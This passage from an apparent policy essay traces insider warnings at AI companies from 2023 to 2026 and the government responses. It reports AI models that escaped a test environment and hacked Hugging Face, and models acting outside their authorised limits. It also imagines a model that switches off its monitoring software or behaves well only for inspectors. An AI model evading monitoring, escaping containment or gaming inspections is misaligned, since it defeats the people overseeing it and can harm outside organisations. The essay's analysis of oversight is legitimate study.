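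Executives are more open to suspicion. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". His company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. But the first of the three measures Amodei proposed that week was independent oversight of how companies develop their models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng, 2026). Officials wouldn't have to believe Amodei to accept that proposal, because the overseers could check his claims themselves.

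A company's motives are a good reason to examine the rules it asks for, but weak evidence that the danger is imaginary. For example, Philip Morris supported tobacco regulation in 2009, and cigarettes really were dangerous. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) argue similarly in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that AI executives' calls for a slowdown may be self-serving, but that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

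### When many insiders agree

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Sceptics doubt that the signatories formed their opinions independently. Many signatories read the same essays and have the same friends, and Lambert says people at these companies work with "a religious energy". Shared beliefs reduce the value of each extra warning, though how much is partly a statistical question.

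Public attention can create a false impression of agreement too. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) draws on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's concept of an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. The resignation statement of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about a million views. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million, but the larger audience doesn't make it more credible. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the theory doesn't imply that a widely repeated claim is false.

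Some colleagues who still worked at Anthropic supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, also confirmed part of the account. Their support adds little on the risk of extinction, because they belong to the community whose judgement the sceptics doubt. But Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger also said Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. He is in a good position to know, and the admission was awkward for his employer. A shared subculture could explain why he thinks the missing plan matters, but it is much less likely to have led him to say falsely that there is no plan.

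### What a government has to justify

Someone who thinks the insiders are probably right could still object to halting an industry on their word. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that imposes heavy burdens has to give the people who bear them a justification they can examine, and an expert's fear isn't one. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions.

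Stopping a training run because of one employee's testimony would also set a precedent that others could exploit. A competitor could pay for such testimony, or an official could use it against a company that had fallen out of favour. The unpublished export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 shows how little a government may have to explain, although no insider is known to have prompted it.

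A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary either. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a sensible default when a company risks only its own money, but it is less convincing when the company may be putting other people at risk without their consent, since leaving it alone may then also impose a risk they could reasonably object to.

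Another difficulty is that the evidence that could justify a halt is often on the company's servers, where only insiders can see it. If officials need public proof before they may ask to see the evidence, they will see it only if the company volunteers it or somebody leaks it.

### Grounds to inquire and grounds to halt

Most of the sceptics don't go that far. Lambert wants companies to be more transparent so that more scientists can study their models, and wants the state to punish them for unintentional crimes. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, dismisses the insiders' forecast entirely but still calls for intervention. In his view OpenAI ran reckless experiments that led to the breach of Hugging Face, and officials can respond to that conduct without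 taking a position on extinction.

President Trump came closer to the strict view in September 2026, when he called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. But none of the sceptics' arguments supports refusing to investigate. They show that insider alarm is weak evidence, which can still be enough to start an inquiry.

Suppose an engineer tells a regulator that a model still in training has been switching off its monitoring software, and that managers have decided to carry on. Even if she has feared AI for years, that isn't enough to dismiss a specific claim about what the model did. She is describing something she saw, so her skill as a forecaster hardly matters. She might still be lying or mistaken. She has no documents and the company denies her account, so only an inspection of its systems could show who is right.

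The two thresholds can be far apart. In an invented example, a six-month halt costs $5 billion and would prevent $50 billion of harm if she is right. On cost alone, the halt is worthwhile only if the chance that she is right exceeds 10%. An inspection costs $5 million and has a 50% chance of confirming a real danger, after which officials order the halt. If she is right, the inspection is therefore worth $22.5 billion on average, half of the $45 billion left after paying for the halt. So the inspection is worthwhile if the chance that she is right exceeds about one in 4,500. Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust any precise probability here, but officials don't need one to see that a warning much too weak to justify a halt can still easily justify an inspection.

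In practice the threshold has to be higher, because inspectors are scarce and companies have trade secrets to protect. A regulator could reasonably ask whether the insider had access to what they describe, and whether the claim is specific enough that an inspection could disprove it. The engineer's report meets both criteria, but Coxon's charge that two companies are "gambling with our lives" fails the second because no log or test result could refute it.

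The inspection might not settle the matter, because a model that recognises tests may behave well for inspectors and differently once they leave. Sceptics could then fairly complain that no result would ever clear the company. Inspectors can reduce the problem by starting with logs from before the complaint and questioning the engineer's colleagues separately. If they find nothing and the company hasn't obstructed them, the case for a halt is weaker than it was before the inspection.

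The training run might also finish before the inspectors do. Officials could immediately order the company to preserve its logs, which would cost little, or they could suspend the run for a few days. At the invented price above, each week of suspension would cost about $190 million, so it would need stronger grounds than an inspection but far weaker ones than a six-month halt. The suspension would have to expire on a fixed date, because if officials kept renewing it without finding anything, they would be halting the training on the engineer's word alone.

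## AI insiders' warnings from 2023 to August 2026

Between May 2023 and August 2026, insiders at the leading AI companies resigned publicly, signed open letters, leaked contracts, complained to a regulator and testified in the Senate. Officials responded to most of these disclosures, usually by asking the companies questions.

### Hinton and the OpenAI board

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the technology's dangers. He expressed concern but disclosed nothing about Google's models, and he said the company had acted responsibly. In October the Biden administration ordered developers to report on very large training runs, which counts as compulsory information on the ladder of intervention. Hinton probably helped make the subject respectable, but it is hard to call him the trigger,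 because ChatGPT had already put AI on governments' agendas and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was himself calling for safety requirements.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The directors weren't employees, but they had inside knowledge of the company and could remove its chief executive, which no government could. They said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes the five days before he returned. It later emerged, according to a letter to Altman published by Senator Warren's office (2024), that the directors had worried partly about selling advances before anyone understood the consequences, and that they accused him of withholding information. Three of the four who voted against him lost their seats. An independent investigation of the allegations produced no written report,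 according to Tech Brew.

The episode did lead to a binding demand. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2024 that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had subpoenaed OpenAI in December 2023 while investigating whether the company had misled its investors. The directors' statement about candour plausibly triggered it. But the SEC was not asking about how OpenAI trained its models.

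### Departures and exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, and Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike followed in May. Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman and had raised alarms about powerful AI systems, according to NZ Herald. Leike had led OpenAI's work on controlling systems more capable than people. On 17 May, four days after the company announced GPT-4o, he posted that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He published no records to support this complaint.

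Leopold Aschenbrenner, another researcher who left OpenAI that spring, wrote a memo about security he considered terrible at the company and shared it with the board after a serious breach, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. The company reprimanded him for going to the board and later fired him for allegedly leaking information. OpenAI has denied that it fired him over his security concerns. His memo was the kind of confidential report that companies say they want, and it went to the board, which was formally responsible for overseeing management.

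The disclosure that got the quickest result was about OpenAI's contracts with departing staff. The company had been asking them to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, which bar a person from criticising a present or former employer. Anyone who refused, or who signed and then criticised the company, risked losing shares they had already earned. Vox revealed the practice in mid-May and published some of the documents on 22 May. The next day, OpenAI sent a memo releasing former employees from the terms. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) notes that Altman had to retreat from the threat to employees' equity.

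OpenAI made the change without an official having to order it. The documents proved exactly what the company had done, few people were willing to defend the practice, and OpenAI lost very little by giving it up. These three conditions would rarely all hold for a leaked safety test.

### The right-to-warn letter

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two had connections to Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign openly. Hinton and fellow AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

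The signatories asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticising it over risks, and will not punish such criticism by withholding financial benefits that a person has already earned.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns about risks with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
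3. It will support a culture of open criticism, and let current and former employees raise these concerns with the public or any of those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against current or former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Under the fourth principle, the signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should try an adequate anonymous process first once one existed. Until then, the signatories said, employees should remain free to go to the public.

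The letter mentioned human extinction among the possible consequences of AI, but the signatories made modest requests of companies, not governments. Their main legal argument was that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. An engineer who reports that a model is dangerous, unlike one who reports fraud, may be describing something lawful.

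### Congress and the securities regulator

In July 2024, three employees told the *Washington Post* that OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush a new testing protocol so that GPT-4o could launch in May. The company invited staff to a launch party before the testing had begun, according to Sun Journal, which carried the report. OpenAI's spokesperson told the newspaper that "we didn’t cut corners on our safety process" but admitted that the launch had been stressful, Press Herald (2024) reported.

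Other insiders complained to the SEC, whose rules forbid employers from obstructing people who want to report violations of securities law. In a letter to the SEC's chair on 1 July, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the financial rewards that Congress had created for successful whistleblowers. The complaint became public on 13 July. A year later, the SEC had announced no penalty.

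Members of Congress sent OpenAI three letters within eighteen days. According to The Decoder, five senators asked about its safety practices and working conditions on 22 July, in response to press reports based partly on former employees' accounts. OpenAI replied on 31 July that it had voided the non-disparagement terms and had opened an anonymous hotline in March.

The next day, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote a letter that described the hurried tests of GPT-4o, but his three numbered questions were about the agreements, employees' requests to speak to federal authorities, and SEC investigations, not about what the tests had found.

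Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, followed on 8 August. They asked how many reports the hotline had received and how many had reached the board. They also asked for a list of every time a product had bypassed safety protocols. In one such case, already public, Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 before OpenAI's safety board approved it. Microsoft admitted this only after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and journalists pressed the company.

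OpenAI was negotiating to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, early access to its next model. Warren and Trahan asked whether the institute would be able to delay or stop a release, a power that no statute gave it. They also observed that OpenAI's employees seemed to raise concerns publicly only after a product was out, which is too late to stop its release.

Warren and Trahan evidently relied on press coverage for some of this. They attributed to the open letter a statement that its signatories had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", but the letter does not contain that statement, and their footnote cites a *New York Times* article about the letter. The mistake is minor, but it shows how little first-hand information legislators had.

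On September 17, 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who had dismissed Sam Altman, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the right-to-warn letter. Saunders testified that, for long periods, hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models. The subcommittee had no inspectors to send to check his claim.

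### California's two bills

California came closer to regulating training. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt a safety protocol before training and to be able to shut a model down completely. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them for anything risky, and could give the public a false sense of security.

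Newsom then asked three experts to oversee a report on the subject, and Bommasani and colleagues published it in June 2025. They cited the right-to-warn letter in their section on whistleblowers and took up its legal argument. They noted that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy might break no law, and suggested that protections could cover more than illegal acts. But to describe how the risks had grown since the veto, they relied mostly on what companies had published about their own models. OpenAI, for instance, had written that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

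Insiders also contributed as experts. Toner and Miles Brundage both reviewed a draft of the report. Brundage had left OpenAI in October 2024 and had encountered difficulties there over the research he wanted to publish, according to Fortune (2024). Former insiders in this role can tell the people drafting a law what a safety test involves and where a company might find a loophole, without revealing any secrets.

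On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. These new legal duties are one rung above compulsory information. But SB 53 dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement and gave no official the power to stop a training run. The insiders probably strengthened the case for the whistleblower protections. The rest of the law owes more to the legislators who had failed to enact SB 1047, and to companies that found disclosure easier to accept than that bill.

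### The resignations of February 2026

Several researchers, including Anthropic's Mrinank Sharma, left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026 (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). The complaints at OpenAI had little in common. KFGO reported that one researcher resigned because she feared that advertising in ChatGPT could manipulate users, and that an engineer posted about feeling an "existential threat" from AI. OpenAI also fired a safety executive who had opposed its plans for erotic content. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

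No known official response followed. An official would have had to treat the departures as several separate problems, although the press covered them as one wave of alarm. Only some of those problems concerned the dangers of more capable models, and none of the OpenAI complaints gave a regulator grounds to question a training run.

### The Hugging Face breach and the earlier warnings

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, broken into Hugging Face's systems and stolen data. According to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*, the company said the models had acted on their own. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote in a letter to the company that Hugging Face's staff had already detected and disrupted the intrusion by the time OpenAI made contact.

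Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the employees said that the company added no security measures. Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman of the *New York Times*, who saw the messages, revealed the exchange on 29 September in a report that The Straits Times and Business Standard republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

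OpenAI answered that it takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them, but needs to improve faster, according to 杨's (2026) Chinese summary of the report, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company had also missed several signs, weeks before the breach, that models were getting out of their test environments.

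The emails deserve more weight than most of the earlier warnings because they identified a specific gap in a specific process. There is also some evidence that closing the gap would have helped. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI ran its new monitoring system on a replay of the incident in October, and the system flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. However, the engineers who built the system knew what had happened, so the result makes it look better than it is. No one knows how many similar emails were false alarms.

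The emails stayed inside the company, as Ed Pierson's warnings at Boeing did before the second 737 MAX crash, so no regulator saw them. A regulator that had seen them might not have been able to do much, because the European Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties on model providers, and no US federal agency had routine power to inspect how a company tested its models.

Congress moved faster than it had in 2024, when seven weeks passed between the right-to-warn letter and the first of the senators' letters. On 31 July, ten days after the disclosure, the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, Andy Ogles, and its senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, wrote to OpenAI. On 10 August Representative Greg Casar and 28 colleagues sent more questions, including whether OpenAI left models unmonitored by default during testing. House Democrats also asked for hearings, but The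 Next Web saw no sign that the Speaker, Mike Johnson, had changed his mind about light regulation.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave Representative Casar only partial answers. Neither company released the logs he had asked for, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Anthropic did not say how many times in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised limits. Casar called both replies insufficient and set a new deadline, but he could do little else without a subpoena.

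An insider helped direct the next inquiry. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter quoting an unnamed OpenAI employee, who had told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Senator Richard Blumenthal's first request was for a list of every such incident. The employee's remark had given him reason to ask about more incidents, but it could not compel OpenAI to hand anything over.

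### What the warnings triggered

The table gives the highest rung that officials reached within a year of each warning, or by early December 2026 for the most recent ones. The last column gives an estimate of whether the warning was the trigger.

| Date | Warning | Form | Highest official response | Was the warning the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Hinton leaves Google | Resignation statement | Compulsory information (reporting order) | Probably not |
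| November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman | Directors' statement | Compulsory information (SEC subpoena) | Plausibly, on the treatment of investors |
| April–May 2024 | Departures from OpenAI and its exit agreements | Resignations and leaked contracts | Inquiry (congressional letters) | Yes, mainly on employees' rights |
| June 2024 | Right-to-warn letter | Open letter | Inquiry (congressional letters) | Partly, on employees' rights |
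| July 2024 | Rushed GPT-4o tests and the SEC complaint | Anonymous interviews and a report to a regulator | Inquiry (congressional letters) | Yes, mainly on employees' rights |
| September 2024 | Employees support SB 1047 | Open letter | Veto, with SB 53 signed just over a year later | Partly, for SB 53's whistleblower terms |
| September 2024 | Toner and Saunders testify | Testimony | Inquiry (the hearing itself) | Yes |
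| February 2026 | Resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic | Public statements | None known | No response to explain |
| Months before July 2026 | Two OpenAI employees object to weak monitoring | Internal emails | None before the breach, then compulsory information (EU) | No, the breach was |

Kingdon's account of policy windows helps explain why employees' rights dominate the table. Grassley had campaigned against restrictive non-disclosure agreements for more than a decade, and Warren and Trahan cited three whistleblower bills they had already introduced for other fields. When OpenAI's contracts leaked, all three legislators already had a remedy to propose. Nobody in Congress had a comparable proposal for suspending a training run. Legislators can also judge a contract much more easily than a model, and they can object to a gag clause without taking a view on whether AI is dangerous.

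These gains may matter later if they bring better information to officials with the power to act on it, but they don't amount to control over training. No government ordered a company to stop a training run in response to any of these warnings. The nearest thing to a halt was OpenAI's own decision to pause training its most capable models. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to ask the company to maintain the pause until independent oversight existed. In the same letter, they cited the two employees' emails and complained that OpenAI's earlier reply to Casar had left them out.

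## The Coxon resignation and the government response

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 is the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether one insider's warning can make a government act. It reached a far larger audience than earlier resignations from AI companies. Senators of both parties were already negotiating a bill on AI's most serious risks, but the negotiations stalled within three weeks of his resignation.

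### What Coxon claimed

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pre-training, made different complaints about his two employers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected any rival to be less responsible.

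Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he didn't accuse either of faking it. He also objected to private companies making the decision alone, and called their race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (Euronews, 2026).

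That is an argument for government involvement, but Coxon said little about what officials should do, and Forlini faulted him for this. The Israeli news site Calcalist did report his suggestion that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might eventually be needed to prevent a global race. Such a ban would be among the strongest forms of intervention. A senator who agreed with him would still have had to work out which agency should impose the ban, on whom and for how long.

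Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied publicly the next day that "Jacob is correct here", but added that he believed the company was trying its best. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned. He said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

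These replies mattered because Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and the company could otherwise have described him as a newcomer who misunderstood it. Three current employees voluntarily went on the record about their employer's weaknesses, which legislators normally have to call a hearing to achieve.

### An audience of over 100 million

Axios reported that Coxon's post had over 115 million views by the following day. Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024, which made a similar complaint, drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg reported roughly one million views in two days for Mrinank Sharma's post about leaving Anthropic in February 2026, while The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* gives more than seven million. Coxon's post had about 16 times as many views as even that higher figure.

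The argument had hardly changed since Leike's post, so something else must explain most of the difference. Lichtenberg thinks the most likely explanation is public anger about data centres. Polls first found a majority against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Coxon's audience already distrusted the industry, though mostly for other reasons.

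A large audience also helps with only part of what a warning has to achieve. Using the invented probabilities from earlier, an insider who has learned of a danger and spoken about it has a 6% chance of bringing about timely action (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3). If publicity raised the chance of being believed from 0.5 to 0.9, the total would rise only to about 11%, because officials would still need a usable power and the willingness to use it.

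### The chief executives and the markets

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed independent monitoring of models during development, industry-wide regulation, and global regulation, according to *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and, like Amodei, promised to admit "independent evaluators with employee-like access". Elon Musk also agreed.

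Amodei and Altman had both shown support for slowing down before Coxon resigned. Amodei had signed the AI company employees' July letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026), and by the end of that month Altman had spoken of the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The resignation may have affected when Amodei published and how much he was prepared to promise. But he had other reasons to reassure people at the time, because his company was preparing to go public and answering for its models' attacks on three organisations.

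AI shares fell on Monday 14 September, the first trading day after the essay. Nvidia closed down 3.3%, Advanced Micro Devices fell 4%, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 13%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The wider market fell less, with the Nasdaq index down 1%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

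Sunil and The News International both attribute the fall to the executives' statements, which came four days after Coxon's post. That makes sense, because chief executives, unlike a departing researcher, decide how many chips their companies buy. The prices don't show whether investors feared new laws or expected the companies to slow down voluntarily.

### Three weeks in the Senate

Congress seemed to move quickly. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The main negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

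Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, described the proposal on 11 September. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also stop states from enforcing some of their own laws on the same risks. By 15 September the negotiators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

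A power to block releases would not have let anyone stop a training run. The duty of care might have applied earlier, since a company required to design a safe model must make some of the relevant choices before and during training. If the commerce secretary could have asked for proof at that stage, officials would have learned about a dangerous run while it was still going on. The senators hadn't settled the wording that would have determined whether the secretary could ask that early.

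Gold (2026) reported on 11 September, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, that senators again disagreed over how far to go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. She opposed replacing state laws with a federal standard that was too weak.

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found on 15 September that no AI safety bill had a critical mass of support. Several senators said Republicans hadn't discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day. Any bill would also have had to pass the House, whose Speaker, Mike Johnson, wanted companies to regulate themselves. The House planned to sit for only one week before the election on 3 November, and the Senate for only three.

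Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that on 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". The two senators had not introduced the Cruz–Klobuchar bill.

Other legislators had proposals, most of them older than the resignation. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act in autumn 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department and require developers to submit their most advanced models before deployment. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote on 15 September.

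In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had proposed the FRONTIER Act by early August, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026). Roll Call describes a measure from the pair that would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and would override state laws on AI development for three years. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security shutdown bill mentioned earlier. Senator John Kennedy preferred a switch that the companies controlled. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that he thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election.

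Of these legislators, only Senator Bernie Sanders promised what Coxon had suggested. The day after the post, he said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, Huamani reported. The legislation had almost no chance of passing that autumn because Republicans controlled both chambers and Johnson explicitly opposed a moratorium.

### Federal control over releases

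The executive branch was already influencing which models companies released while senators debated a power to block them. President Trump signed an order on 2 June suggesting that AI companies share their latest models with the government for a 30-day review before release, according to Semafor. Ten days later, Anthropic switched off Mythos and Fable in response to the Commerce Department's export-control letter. In September, Hawley told reporters that the administration was doing some testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

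This practice began at least three months before Coxon resigned, so he can't have caused it. The lack of a new statute also doesn't fully explain why his warning led to so little, because officials had taken two models off the market in June under existing law. If the president had found Coxon persuasive, he could have tried something similar in September, but he called the fears a hoax.

Officials can use an informal power quickly, but companies and the public can't easily tell what would lead them to use it. LawAI, a legal research organisation, criticises the use of legal authorities that were not designed for frontier AI and that offer the affected company no due process. An insider who wanted the government to stop a dangerous model wouldn't know which official to approach or what evidence that official would need.

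On 4 October, less than a month after the resignation, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, to be led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. This was a change of position for Trump, who had recently dismissed the danger. But setting up the task force does not bind any company, and the summer's hacks could explain its creation at least as well as Coxon's post.

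### What the companies did themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic restrained themselves more than the US government restrained them that autumn, but accounts differ on how much. Huamani reported that both companies paused some evaluations after the July breaches while they added monitoring. According to Nolan, both also took steps to pause training. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its most capable public model.

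These reports are compatible if OpenAI stopped some runs and continued others. Outsiders had no way to check, which is a weakness of any voluntary pause. Later in September, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reports on 28 September said it had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. If those reports are right, OpenAI blocked a release on the basis of its own tests while the Senate was still debating whether to block one.

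The European Commission did use binding powers, but its formal demands for information and the investigations it was preparing by early December followed incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed themselves. Coxon's post gave the Commission no new incident to investigate.

| Date in 2026 | Act | Who acted | Binding on a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Order suggesting a 30-day review before release | US president | No |
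| 12 June | Export-licence requirement for Mythos and Fable | US Commerce Department | Yes |
| After the July breaches | Pause in some evaluations | OpenAI and Anthropic | No, voluntary |
| After the July breaches | Formal demands for information | European Commission | Yes |
| 12 September | Promises to admit independent evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | No, voluntary |
| 10–29 September | Talks on a duty of care and blocked releases | US senators | No, unfinished |
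| 28 September (reported) | GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | OpenAI | No, voluntary |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force announced | US president | No |

Some of the firmest resistance to AI's growth in 2026 came from opposition to data centres and had little to do with insiders. Lichtenberg reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict data centres. Such delays don't stop any particular training run, but they can keep a company from getting the computers it needs to train a larger model.

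Congress had similar priorities. At the end of September, the only AI measure it could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on consumers' electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

### Whether the resignation caused the Senate's push

The Senate talks had led to no intervention by the end of September, so the resignation can't have triggered one there, but it might have triggered the burst of negotiation. LaCasse (2026), citing Semafor's sources, writes that Coxon's resignation largely motivated the bill.

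Klobuchar and Thune had planned an autumn push for their AI bill before Coxon resigned. On 30 July, almost six weeks before the resignation, Klobuchar said that they would advance a bill "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). A dispute with Anthropic put the bill on hold at one point, when the two senators and Cruz were close to proposing it, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks, but objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to obtain injunctions.

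Semafor's sources may have meant only that the resignation made a slow negotiation urgent, which is plausible. Within about two days of the post, Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and the report of an imminent bill appeared. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. Lichtenberg says none of the earlier warnings he reviewed had drawn such an immediate response from different parties.

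The July breaches better explain what the senators were discussing. Lieu and Moran introduced their kill-switch bill within days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter. A law firm's briefing dated 8 September, the day Coxon posted, already described the bill as a response to hacks by rogue models (Faegre Drinker, *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back*, 2026). According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that an even earlier event, the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model, had motivated her to support the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, another product of her negotiations with Obernolte.

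On 16 September, twenty organisations, joined by Daniel Kokotajlo and other individuals, wrote to the Senate that the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" required a strong response. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they asked for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits, but not for a halt to training.

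The chief executives' statements can't explain the first burst of activity, because Amodei published two days after Gold's report that the bill was gaining momentum. The statements may have kept attention on the subject the following week. The election gave politicians a reason to take a position on AI, but left them only a few weeks in Washington to turn that position into law.

Coxon probably made a planned negotiation more urgent for several days, but the breaches probably did more than Coxon to put shutdowns and blocked releases on the agenda. No one can be certain what would have happened in September if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic, but Klobuchar's promise in July suggests that the senators would have been negotiating anyway.

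### How the four views fared

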